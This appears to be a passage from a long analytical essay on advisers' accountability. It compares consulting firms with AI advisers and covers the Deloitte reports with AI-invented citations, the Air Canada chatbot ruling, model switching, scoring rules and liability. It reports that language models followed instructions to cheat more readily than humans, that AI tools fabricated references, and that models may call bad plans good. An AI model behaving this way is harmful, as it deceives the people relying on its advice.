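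Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for human agents and for language models. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out instructions to cheat fully, and specific prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't end it. A manager could ask an AI adviser to "find a case for closing the division" and get one that a human consultant might have refused to write. The experiment didn't test whether anyone would punish the manager less because an AI wrote the case. Newer models may also refuse more often.

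### An airline's chatbot and employers' layoffs

Air Canada tried and failed to avoid liability for its chatbot's bad advice. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly answered that customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, and the airline refused to give him the discount. Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) the tribunal called this a remarkable submission, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

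The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerns what a company owes a customer, while a manager worries about what the board will think. Air Canada would probably have owed Moffatt the same money if a human contractor had given the wrong answer. But it could then have tried to recover the money from the contractor, which it can't do with a chatbot because a chatbot has no money.

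Some employers who attribute job cuts to AI may be trying to appeal to investors rather than shift blame. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced layoffs and employers' stated reasons for them, linked about 55,000 U.S. job cuts to AI in 2025, less than 5% of the 1.2 million it counted. Oxford Economics suspected in January 2026 that some companies were presenting ordinary layoffs as good news, since investors would rather hear about AI than about weak demand or past over-hiring. Such claims are hard to check. When Amazon announced 14,000 office job cuts in October 2025, it told staff in a memo that AI was transforming business, but days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts weren't really driven by AI.

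In these cases AI is the workers' replacement, and nobody claims that it advised the employer to fire them. Employers who cite AI still take credit for the decision. Citing it seems to give them legitimacy with investors more than protection from blame, and laid-off staff may be angrier to hear that software has replaced them.

### Why software makes a weaker shield than a firm

A board that is angry with a consulting firm can demand its money back, summon the partner in charge and tell other clients, but it can't do much to an AI adviser. The company that sells the AI could take the blame instead, but it usually writes its terms to avoid that. In its 2025 consumer terms, for example, OpenAI capped its liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was greater. It also told users not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice, so a manager who relied on it anyway had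 ignored a written warning.

Consulting firms limit their liability too. Deloitte Australia's letterhead, for example, carries a notice that its liability is limited by a professional standards scheme. But consulting firms can protect clients from blame better than an AI developer can, because their senior people will apologise to a particular client and their name makes hiring them look prudent. An AI developer also has a reputation to protect, but it has so many customers that it has little reason to apologise to one of them for a bad restructuring plan.

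The less blame an adviser absorbs, the more accurate it has to be to attract a manager. In the earlier example, a firm that failed 30% of the time and took 60% of the blame left the manager with an expected blame of 0.30 × 40 = 12. Suppose an AI adviser leaves the manager with 80% of the blame. Before fees, it matches the firm only if it fails at most 15% of the time, half as often as the firm, because 0.15 × 80 = 12. The client would gain from this, because the AI would have to give better advice to be chosen.

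But the manager would do better to hire a firm that uses the same AI. If that firm also fails 15% of the time and still takes 60% of the blame, the manager's expected blame falls to 6. Even if the firm added errors of its own, the manager would prefer it to using the AI directly until its failure rate reached 30%. Direct use would be much cheaper for the client, but the manager bears only a small part of the fee.

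If Feier and colleagues' result holds for advice in companies, these numbers should be reversed, and software protects clients from blame better than human advisers do. But their experiment, like the one in Zurich, was very unlike a boardroom.

### Consultants' reports with AI's mistakes in them

In the first of the big cases, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte A$440,000 to review the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic papers that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Australian Financial Review exposed the errors in August. Deloitte later acknowledged that it had not at first told the department that it had used AI, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). According to The Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical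 behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, the firm repaid A$97,587, which is 22% of the fee.

Deloitte shielded the department well from blame. Its Australian chief executive sent the department's head a signed letter of apology, which no chatbot subscription includes. In the letter, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for not following proper review procedures. The partner in charge of the report was due to leave by December, and the department's head understood that the firm had disciplined staff. The department could keep the report's recommendations, which didn't change, while Deloitte took the blame for the invented sources.

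In November 2025 The Independent, a news outlet in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, found at least four false citations in Deloitte Canada's 526-page plan for staffing the province's health service. Some credited real researchers with papers they had never written, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). Deloitte Canada replied that it stood by its recommendations and had used AI only to support a small number of citations.

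The health department also defended the report, saying the false citations had not affected the forecasting model that gave it its long-term value. *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) describes government emails that list Deloitte among those who had approved a draft reply to The Independent's questions. The department says it consulted the firm only to confirm the timeline of its review, and the health minister rejected the draft and wrote another. Still, a client that has based its plans on a report has a reason to defend it, because if the report loses its legitimacy, the plans may too.

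Deloitte was also hard to punish. The province's accounting watchdog opened an investigation, then concluded in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction. The province had hired Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that isn't registered with the watchdog, while the registered accounting firm is Deloitte LLP. Chris Bruce, the resident who had complained, told Brake that the consultants were using the accountants' good reputation to sell lower-quality work. If he is right, clients get legitimacy from the accountants' reputation, even though the accountants' professional standards don't apply to the advice they are buying.

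In June 2026 KPMG withdrew a report on how organisations use AI that it had published the previous October. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had told the Financial Times that the report's descriptions of them were wrong. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, attributed the errors to AI (Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*). No client had paid for the report, so KPMG had no fee to refund and any harm was to its reputation.

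Deloitte's report on Wellington City Council, released in November 2025, concluded that the council employed 330 people too many. In September 2026 the mayor, Andrew Little, said that AI had written "large chunks" of the report and that most of it was a waste of time, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026). Council papers showed that Deloitte had counted vacant posts as well as filled ones, treated part-time staff as full-time, and assumed that any job with "project" in its title duplicated another. The council said a more accurate figure was 284, or 14% lower, before correcting for other doubtful assumptions. Deloitte said that it was satisfied with its conclusions and that a person has to sign off any analysis.

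People could have made all of these mistakes without AI, and Little didn't say which parts AI had written. Still, the remark shows that critics can now attack a consultant's report by saying that AI wrote some of it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, and less still if a third party revealed it. A firm that sells legitimacy therefore has a reason to keep its use of AI secret, despite the risk of exposure.

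Western Australia held Deloitte responsible for errors in a report even though the report disclosed that the firm had used AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. The state had paid for a cost-benefit analysis of merging three universities in Perth. In October 2026 a Reddit post pointed out invented references, and the government told the firm to correct and reissue the report (Times Higher Education, *Revise and resubmit*, 2026). Guardian Australia then found wrong totals in the appendix, including a sum of two costs given as A$399 million that should have been A$659 million. The government wrote to Deloitte to speed up a refund, but also said it had been assured that the errors didn't change the findings (Stanciuc, *Western Australia seeks refund from Deloitte over flawed AI-aided report*, 2026).

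In all five cases, outsiders reported the errors: journalists, academics, the organisations described or people on the internet. An invented reference is one of the easiest faults to find in a report, since anyone can search for the title. If clients paying hundreds of thousands of dollars don't check the references, they are unlikely to notice poor reasoning.

### Who paid, and who hired the firm again

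The four paying clients had recovered very little by the latest accounts.

| Client | Fee | Money back | Later work for Deloitte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian employment department | A$440,000 | A$97,587 | Department would not say; other federal contracts continued |
| Newfoundland and Labrador health department | About C$1.6 million | None announced by March 2026 | A second project was already under way |
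| Wellington City Council | NZ$435,000 | None reported in September 2026 | Unknown |
| Western Australian government | A$166,000 | State was pressing for a refund in October 2026 | Too early to tell |

Newfoundland was still "reviewing options related to compensation" ten months after publishing the report, according to paNOW's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). Its 2023 contract had no provisions on AI, which may have weakened its claim. Taxpayers therefore paid most of the direct cost in these cases, as well as for the time officials spent dealing with the errors.

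Whether clients hired the firm again is harder to establish. In June 2025, Newfoundland's health department picked Deloitte to review nurse staffing, but the false citations in the firm's earlier report didn't come to light until November, so the department had no reason to avoid the firm. The Western Australian report is also dated 2025, and the state may have commissioned it before the federal errors became public.

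Canada's federal government is a slightly better test. In September 2025, after the Australian errors became public but before the Canadian ones did, it gave Deloitte a contract worth up to C$1.1 million for advice on using AI. paNOW's *Feds defend $1.1-million Deloitte contract for AI advice after firm admitted mistakes* (2025) reports that the government defended the contract that December and said it would be premature to judge the work before it was finished. Keeping a contract is a weaker sign of confidence than signing a new one, because cancelling can be expensive.

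The best records come from Australia, where the Department of Finance's *Use of consultants* (2026) lists federal consultancy contracts by firm. Deloitte won 94 contracts worth A$47.1 million in the year to June 2025, and 26 worth A$11.8 million in the following six months. Compared with half of the previous year's total, that was 45% fewer contracts and about half the value. The time of year doesn't explain the drop, since the total number of consultancy contracts was only 7% lower on the same measure.

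Deloitte's loss of about half of this business could easily be ordinary variation rather than an effect of the scandal. EY, which had nothing to do with the report, also won 47% fewer consultancies than its earlier pace implied, while KPMG won slightly more. The six months also include several weeks before the errors became public and three months before the refund, so some of the 26 contracts were certainly not a result of forgiveness.

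Deloitte also kept existing government work. While the Department of Finance was investigating whether Deloitte had broken the government's code of conduct for suppliers, it had a seven-year, A$9.1 million contract with the firm for property advice. The department's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) mentions the contract and notes that three successive reports to the Senate had recorded no breaches of the code. Those reports cover only consultancies worth A$2 million or more, so they would not have shown a breach in the A$440,000 welfare review.

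## When clients switch to more accurate advice, and whether they will with AI

Clients do sometimes leave poor advisers, despite the motives described so far. The best example is the rise of index funds, which over more than 40 years took business from fund managers who tried to beat the market and mostly failed. Businesses switch AI models much faster, but most of the evidence for this comes from coding, where users can quickly see whether the model got it right.

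### How index funds took over

According to Lakonishok and colleagues, the 200 largest U.S. pension plans had 2.5% of their assets in index funds in 1980 and 5% in 1984. The share jumped to 10.5% in 1985, after two bad years for managers who picked stocks. In 1983, for example, the average pension fund in the researchers' sample returned 17.8%, while the S&P 500 returned 22.5%. So some clients responded to poor results. But the growth then stalled, and the share in 1990 was 14.4%, slightly lower than in 1987.

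The closest current figures cover mutual funds and exchange-traded funds, not pension plans, so they don't continue the same series. In June 2026, index funds held 63.8%, or $15.2 trillion, of the money in U.S. funds that invest in American shares, according to the Investment Company Institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026).

Clients could switch because they could both measure their managers against the index and buy the index instead. A pension fund that saw its managers trail the S&P 500 could move the money into a cheap fund that held the same stocks. A company that regrets its last restructuring has no such alternative. Fund managers also reported returns that clients could compare directly with the index, although many managers responded by proposing a different benchmark. Lakonishok and colleagues describe managers who trailed the S&P 500 but told clients they had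 beaten an index better suited to their style, such as one of small, fast-growing companies.

Index funds also became easy to defend. An official whose fund matches the market rarely has to explain why the plan's managers did so badly, and the more plans use index funds, the less likely anyone is to question the choice. Protection from blame, as well as better returns, may have helped index funds spread.

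Luck explains some of the delay. From 1983 to 1989 the average pension fund trailed the index by 1.3 points a year before fees, but the yearly results ranged from 4.7 points behind to 1.1 ahead, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. By the two-standard-error rule used earlier, a client who wanted to be confident that the shortfall was real would have needed

(2 × 2.1/1.3)² ≈ 10 years

Managers' fees of about half a point widened the gap to 1.8 points, which cuts the wait to between five and six years. That wait is for the average of several hundred funds, and a treasurer who looked only at the plan's own managers would have needed longer. Still, luck probably accounts for only one or two decades of the delay.

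Much of the rest probably came from the treasurer's office, where index funds threatened jobs and left officials with fewer people to blame. Officials also compromised by spreading the money across managers with different styles, which Lakonishok and colleagues call closet indexation. Together the managers held something close to the whole market, but each charged for trying to beat it.

If the treasurer's office was the obstacle, the switch should speed up when workers choose their own investments. Lakonishok and colleagues expected this to happen as more retirement plans gave workers control. But in 1990 large plans of that kind had 24% of their assets in the employer's shares and only 15.8% in other shares, so somebody would first have had to persuade workers to diversify.

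The switch is also incomplete. In *How Do Public Pension Plan Returns Compare to Simple Index Investing?*, the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College reviews studies in which U.S. public pension plans trailed simple index portfolios by 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points a year. The true gap may be smaller, because those studies cover an unusually good period for index funds and leave out 2022, when many plans reported much better returns than index portfolios.

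Investors who switched seem to have made the market cheaper. The average annual charge on U.S. equity mutual funds fell from 0.99% in 2000 to 0.40% in 2025, according to the Investment Company Institute's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book*. The average is weighted by assets, so it falls when investors move to cheaper funds as well as when funds cut their fees.

Investment consultants have been much better at keeping clients than the fund managers they recommend. When a client switches to index funds, somebody still has to decide which indexes to hold, and most large U.S. investors still pay a consultant. So a client can give up an inaccurate product and keep paying the adviser who used to recommend it.

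### Forecasts that clients can check every morning

Buyers of weather forecasts don't need to wait decades. Suppose a town council pays for a nightly forecast of whether its roads will freeze. One firm is right on 90% of nights and its rival on 85%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the difference between their results on a single night has a standard deviation of about 47 percentage points, so the council needs

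(2 × 47/5)² ≈ 350 nights

to tell them apart. The real wait should be shorter, because the same odd weather tends to fool both firms.

Even here, the council might choose the worse firm. An official who would be blamed for a crash on an untreated road, but not for wasted salt, may prefer a firm that predicts ice too often. Daily feedback will reveal the exaggeration, but the official will still have a reason to want it. The council would do better to ask the accurate firm for a probability and treat the roads whenever the chance of ice is above, say, 10%. The official could then be just as cautious without relying on exaggerated forecasts.

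### What makes AI advisers easier to replace

AI is far cheaper than a consultant. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the median business using Ramp, an expense-management company, spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October. The average price per million tokens, the chunks of text that AI developers charge for, fell 21% in a month. Clients also have more good systems to choose from. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight over three years.

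Low prices make it easy to try a better system, but also to keep a bad one. In the decision-maker's sum, F is close to zero for a $16 subscription, so even a useless adviser passes unless it does harm. A $500,000 consulting project at least needs the finance director's approval.

A client can also test an AI adviser on old decisions, which is hardly possible with a consultant. In one afternoon, the retailer in the first section could give a model the facts about every shop it opened ten years ago and compare the model's answers with how the shops performed. The retailer would have to watch for cases that appeared in the model's training data.

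Few software developers seem to run such tests when they change models. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined thousands of public code changes that appeared to replace a model its maker was withdrawing. Only 4.5% of the accompanying notes mentioned an evaluation or a set of tests, and only 11% of the changes added any kind of check to the code.

Test results also go out of date quickly. Kim, citing industry trackers, reports that a model now stays on sale for 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with more than a dozen AI products that has had to replace the models behind them roughly every 12 months. If a restructuring takes three years to show results, the model that recommended it will be gone before anyone can judge the advice. So an AI adviser may never build a track record on slow decisions, however many clients it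 has.

Asking a second AI system costs almost nothing, while a second consulting firm may charge as much as the first. But the value of a second opinion depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose two AI advisers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 20% of the time.

- If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. When they agree, they are wrong about 6% of the time.
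- If they share most of their mistakes, they might both be right on 75% of questions and both be wrong on 15%. When they agree, they are wrong about 17% of the time, so the second opinion has barely helped.

Developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models probably share some mistakes, though it is unclear how common these are in business advice. Human consultants who studied at the same business schools also share mistakes, but to a lesser degree. Shared mistakes help an official who wants protection from blame, because everybody else's adviser will have been wrong too.

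Clients also come to depend on a particular system. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the provider stores the client's history and working data, and the client writes software to fit the provider's way of connecting to other tools. In Kim's sample, a typical replacement took 14 new lines of code, but projects that had trained a model further on their own data needed nearly 700. Some large companies plan for this. JPMorgan built a portal through which more than 200,000 employees can use different developers' models, so as "not to be beholden to any one model provider", according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026). A client changing consultants can't switch as easily, because the new firm has to learn about the business from the beginning.

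### How fast businesses change models

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which covers OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among hundreds of models, and business customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud service. On OpenRouter, the leading model usually held first place for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December 2025 handled about 60% of the tokens, and none had been on sale that February. The 2026 version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, still reports frequent turnover among the leading models and developers.

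However, customers often moved to a newer model from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and rival models lost very little. Some older models also kept many of their users, which MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* calls surprising because changing models on OpenRouter is so easy. The paper suggests that trying a new model may be harder than it seems, that users may have built their software around the old one, or that the old one may suit them better.

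Kim's results suggest even more inertia. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the old model's shutdown date, and only 8% of those that named a new model moved to a different developer. Projects that broke when the model disappeared were no more likely to leave its developer than projects that kept working. But the sample probably exaggerates how slowly people switch. It would miss anyone who had switched a year earlier because a better model came out, and some of the projects may no longer have had any users.

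Businesses also tend to start paying a second AI company without dropping the first. The share of businesses using Ramp that paid Anthropic rose from under 1% in mid-2023 to 34.4% in April 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time that month, and by October it led 44.8% to 40.6%. Yet Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* found in January that both companies were losing only about 4% of their business customers a month, and that 79% of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI. Ramp concluded that businesses weren't switching, but they may have been switching more than these figures suggest, because a business can move most of its work to a new model and keep a subscription it hardly uses.

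Firms that pay for two systems don't necessarily use both to check advice. More than half of the Azure customers used only one model in a given month, and most of the others gave over 90% of their work to a single model. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so some of these firms may have been using a rival's models elsewhere.

Consumers are less loyal than organisations. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, describes a study of U.S. card payments that estimated AI companies keep between 20% and 45% of their paying consumers after a year. Switching rose around major model releases. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that only 11% of teams changed providers in a year. This difference fits the idea that people switch more readily when they pay for the advice themselves and have no board to satisfy. But consumers may also switch more because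 it is easier for them, since they have only some saved chats to move, while a company has software, contracts and trained staff.

Clients don't always want the most accurate model. Between May and September 2025, closed models, which only their developer can license, handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens. They cost $1.86 per million tokens, while open models, which anyone can download, cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Customers who paid eight times as much may have needed the extra accuracy, or they may have wanted reliability or a familiar name. More recently, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* pointed to rising use of cheaper models. Picking a cheap model for routine translation can be a sound choice, because extra accuracy may be worth very little there.

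### Why coding is a poor guide to strategy

Most of this evidence concerns work that clients can check. In October 2026 engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. Programming was also the largest use on OpenRouter, at nearly half of the tokens. A programmer can run the code, see whether it works and try another model within minutes, and so can soon tell which model is better. A chief executive who asks whether to close a division has no comparable way to test the answer.

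If clients switch because they can check the answers, they should switch faster in programming than elsewhere. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers adopted new models quickly, while marketing users were slower. But legal users were quick too, although a lawyer may wait years to learn whether advice was right. Legal users also paid only $0.16 per million tokens, so they may have wanted low prices more than better advice. These comparisons can't settle whether checking answers makes clients switch, because they use data from OpenRouter, whose customers are mostly young technology firms.

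Executives could still get better strategy advice because of the models their programmers choose. Demirer and colleagues report that models' scores on different tests are highly correlated, so a company that picks a model for its coding ability probably also gets better advice on other subjects. This is a good reason to expect AI advice to improve even where nobody can check it.

But strategy questions, unlike those coding tests, often have no right answer. The tests also don't show whether a model will tell an executive that a bad plan is good. A developer could win programmers' business by improving its model's coding without fixing that flaw. And a client that gets its AI advice through a consulting firm doesn't choose the model.

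### What should happen in different markets

The predictions in the table are untested inferences from this evidence. "Cover" means legitimacy or protection from blame. An inaccurate AI adviser "persists" if its seller keeps most of its clients for two years after a rival offers clearly more accurate advice at a similar price. Where clients can't check outcomes themselves, researchers would have to pool results from many clients to tell which adviser was more accurate.

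| | Decision-maker mainly wants accuracy | Decision-maker mainly wants cover |
|---|---|---|
| Client can check outcomes | Should not persist, as with coding or forecasts of tomorrow's electricity demand. Refuted if most clients who have seen the results stay with the worse adviser. | Should persist while most similar organisations use the same adviser and make the same mistakes. Refuted if clients quickly leave a popular adviser for an obscure one with a better published record. |
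| Client can't check outcomes | Should often persist, because clients can't see the difference. Refuted if more accurate advisers win most of the clients before anyone publishes results, even among clients that don't use AI for coding. | Should persist longest, mainly inside the services of famous consulting firms. Refuted if famous firms with poor results lose clients as fast as obscure firms with equally poor results. |

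## What accountability would make accuracy pay

Inaccurate advisers can keep their clients when nobody can check the advice or when the decision-maker mainly wants protection from blame. Clients, boards and governments can change both conditions by scoring advisers' forecasts, tying fees to results, making advisers liable for bad advice, or judging decision-makers on how they chose and used an adviser. Scoring suits AI advisers best, because a client can test them on thousands of past cases before buying. Liability suits them worst, since the European Union's new liability rules for software, which apply from 9 December 2026, don't cover a company's financial losses from bad advice.

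### Making exaggeration expensive

Scoring forecasts helps clients who can't judge advice and removes much of the advantage of sounding sure. The adviser states the probability of something the client can check later, and the client then grades the forecast. The usual grade is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible.

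Suppose an adviser believes that a new shop has a 60% chance of making a profit. The average penalty is

- 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 for saying 60%
- 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33 for saying 90%

In general, an adviser who believes p and says q expects a penalty of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The adviser can't change p(1 − p), which depends on how uncertain the event is, so it gets the lowest expected penalty by saying exactly p. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that an adviser scores best, on average, by stating its true belief. Some sensible-looking scoring rules lack this property. Penalizing the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it, for example, rewards exaggeration. An adviser who believes the chance is 60% would then expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60%, 0.42 for saying 90% and 0.40 for claiming certainty.

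One forecast is weak evidence, because the adviser who says 90% still scores better 60% of the time. By the two-standard-error rule used earlier, a client would need about 43 such forecasts to see that 60% was the better answer. That takes less than a year with one forecast a week, but more than 20 years with two a year.

Scoring seems to improve forecasts. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Those who answered for either or both forecast better than those who answered for neither. Answering for accuracy worked better than answering for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But the tournament doesn't show that clients would pay more for the better forecasters.

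Advisers can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions. Suppose one adviser predicts whether large companies will survive the year, gives each a 95% chance, and 95% of them survive. The average score is 0.0475, which looks very good, but anyone could match it by looking up how many companies usually survive. Another adviser predicts which of a client's projects will finish on time. Half of them usually do, and this adviser correctly sorts them into those with a 70% chance and those with a 30% chance. The average score is 0.21, more than four times as bad. But saying 50% every time would score 0.25, so only this adviser has told the client anything new. Clients should therefore compare advisers on the same questions, or compare each adviser with a free forecast of the same events, such as one based on the usual rate.

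Much advice, such as a recommendation to adopt "a more agile structure", contains no forecast, so nobody can score it. A client can ask for forecasts to go with it, such as the chance that the restructure will save £10 million within two years or that more than a tenth of the staff will resign.

Even then, the client learns only what happened after following the advice. A consultant who wants the restructure to go ahead can say that the company has an 85% chance of making a loss without it. If the company restructures, nobody can score that claim, so the consultant can exaggerate without being proved wrong. A retailer with 100 sites could test its adviser's rejections by opening shops at a few of the rejected sites, chosen at random, but a company can't decide at random whether to restructure.

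### Britain's rules for investment consultants

The UK has tried to make advisers' records easier to compare. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that pension trustees struggled to judge their consultants, and it issued an order in June 2019. The order requires fiduciary managers, which make investment decisions for trustees as well as advising them, to use a standard format when they show potential clients their past results, according to the CMA's *Investment Consultants Market Investigation Explanatory Note*.

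The order is much weaker for consultants who only give advice. They don't have to publish the performance of the funds they recommend. If they do, they must make fair comparisons, state their sources and main assumptions, and cover the last five years if the fund is that old. They may use simulated results only if they base them on the real results of the same or a very similar investment and add a warning.

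These rules would make it harder to hide some of the practices that Cookson and colleagues found. But they don't explicitly require consultants to list every fund they have recommended, so a consultant could show accurate results over five years for each of 20 funds and leave out 20 others that did badly. A regulator might decide that this was unfair, but trustees would first have to discover that funds were missing. The CMA also modelled the requirements on existing rules for financial firms, so they may have changed little.

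Trustees also have to set objectives for their consultants. That duty moved from the order into pensions law in October 2022, while the consultants' duties stayed in the order, according to the CMA's *Investment consultants market investigation*. Trustees must now review their consultant's performance against the objectives at least once a year.

Objectives reward accuracy only if they measure it. The Pensions Regulator's *Set objectives for your investment consultant* includes a sample scorecard that gives 30% of the marks for value added. The rest are for areas such as specialist services, help with compliance and a good working relationship, so a consultant whose advice added nothing could still score 70 out of 100. Even the 30% covers some work that needs no skill at picking investments, such as negotiating lower fees.

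There are reasons to give value added so little weight. The regulator warns in its guidance that market noise can distort performance figures, and that good advice may achieve nothing if trustees are slow to act on it. Because of this noise, a one-year score would mostly reflect luck.

Early reports suggest that the objectives made little difference to which consultants trustees hired. mallowstreet's *Have trustees got used to setting consultant objectives?*, published more than two years after the CMA's report, quotes a professional trustee, Natalie Winterfrost, who said that consultants had often written the first draft of their own objectives. Some had filled in the first version of their own assessments. Winterfrost thought the process had led to useful conversations but that few boards were changing consultants because of it. Donny Hay, whose firm evaluates consultants, said that searches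 for new consultants were at an all-time low and called many of the scorecards too vague. The pandemic may partly explain the low number of searches, since some boards were waiting to meet in person.

The government has yet to publish its first review of the trustees' duties, which *The Occupational Pension Schemes (Governance and Registration) (Amendment) Regulations 2022* (2022) require by the end of 2028. DWP, the UK's pensions ministry, put the net value of the regulations at −£4.3 million over ten years in its *Impact Assessment (Final)*. That is less than £3 for every £1 million of the £1.6 trillion or more in pension assets that DWP's *Impact assessment* says these services influence or control, so the rules would pay for themselves if they improved returns even slightly.

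### Fees, refunds and insurance

A contract can give the adviser a reason to be accurate even if the client never learns to judge advice. The simplest way is to pay for results, but luck makes this much less effective than it sounds. Suppose an investment adviser gets 10% of any gain over the market on a $100 million portfolio, and luck gives each year's result a standard deviation of 5%. The table compares this fee with a two-way fee, under which the adviser also pays the client 10% of any shortfall.

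| Adviser's true effect on returns | Average yearly fee if the adviser only shares gains | Average yearly fee if the adviser also shares losses |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | $253,000 | $100,000 |
| Adds nothing | $199,000 | $0 |
| Costs the client 1% | $153,000 | −$100,000 |

An adviser who shares gains but not losses earns an average of $199,000 a year for useless advice, because luck puts the portfolio ahead of the market half the time. The same adviser could double that fee by doubling the risk. If the adviser also shared losses, useless advice would earn nothing on average, and taking more risk wouldn't change that. But even the good adviser would then have to pay the client in about 42% of years, and few advisers would accept that without a fixed fee as well.

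U.S. law lets mutual funds charge more for beating a benchmark only if they also charge less for trailing it. *Incentive Fees and Mutual Funds* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 2003) found signs that funds with these fees were skilled at picking shares, but also that they took more risk than other funds and increased it after doing badly. The fee may not have caused the skill, since good managers have more reason to accept one.

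That kind of self-selection can help clients. Suppose an adviser charges £100,000, spends £70,000 on the work, and promises a full refund if the advice turns out wrong. An adviser who is right 90% of the time keeps £90,000 on average and makes £20,000 profit. One who is right 60% of the time keeps £60,000 and loses £10,000. Only the better adviser can afford the promise, so a client learns more from it than from a claim of 90% confidence.

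The refund works only if both sides can agree on what counts as wrong advice. If a restructure fails, the consultant can say the client carried it out badly, and the client may be tempted to carry it out badly on purpose to get the money back. The Deloitte refunds were for faulty reports, and errors in a report are much easier to prove than errors of judgment.

Advisers paid by results also have a reason to choose results they can control. Suppose a consultant earns 10% of the first year's savings and recommends cutting a training programme. The company saves £2 million that year and the consultant earns £200,000. If untrained staff cost the company £5 million the year after, the consultant still keeps the fee. A longer contract would reduce this problem, but the consultant would have to wait for payment and risk losing some of it because of unrelated events at the company.

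In its guidance, the Pensions Regulator warns trustees about measures that a consultant can easily meet. In its imaginary case study, a consultant offers to give up 10% of its fees for poor service in return for a 5% bonus for excellent service. The trustees like the idea but doubt that they could score the service consistently. On a £100,000 fee, the consultant would earn between £90,000 and £105,000. Because the trustees do the scoring, this gives the consultant a fairly strong incentive to please them but only a weak one to improve its advice on a portfolio of hundreds of millions.

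An insurer loses money when an AI adviser it covers makes mistakes, and it can compare the adviser's results across many clients. Suppose a company makes 1,000 decisions a year with an AI system, and each mistake costs £20,000. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, the mistakes cost £400,000 a year, and at 3% they cost £600,000. An insurer that knew these error rates would charge at least £200,000 more to cover the worse system, and the client could compare the premiums without testing either system.

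The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that insurers at Lloyd's of London had begun to offer such cover through a start-up, Armilla. The policy could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. It covered legal claims by customers and others whom the AI harmed, so it would not compensate a company that had followed bad advice about its own strategy. Payment also depended on the system getting worse, so the policy would not help a client whose system was poor from the start.

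Insurers already have to price AI's mistakes when human advisers repeat them. Law360's *Architects Face Liability Risks Over AI Design Reliance* reports that architects' use of AI is changing how insurers judge the risk of covering them. But AI is harder to insure than a profession because thousands of clients who use the same model may all make the same mistake in the same week, whereas architects mostly make separate mistakes. Insurance can also make an AI adviser more attractive to a manager who wants protection from blame, especially if nobody checks how often the policy pays out.

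### Who pays when the advice is wrong

Liability, like a refund, makes advisers pay for poor work, but the client doesn't have to negotiate it in advance. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, liability is one of the conditions that can keep experts honest. A client who sues for professional negligence has to show more than a bad result. In England, the client must prove that the adviser fell below the standard of a reasonably competent professional and that this caused the loss.

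To prove that advice caused a loss, a client has to prove what would have happened had the advice been different. *Law firm's negligence did not cause investor client's loss* (Rose, 2026) describes a case in which a law firm gave negligent advice on one aspect of buying an investment property, but that advice did not cause the client's loss. A client suing over a restructure would find causation even harder to prove.

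These hurdles can make liability a weak incentive. Suppose a consultant's careless advice costs a client £5 million. There is a 20% chance that the client sues, then a 50% chance that it proves carelessness and a 40% chance that it proves the cause. The consultant should expect to pay

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × £5 million = £200,000

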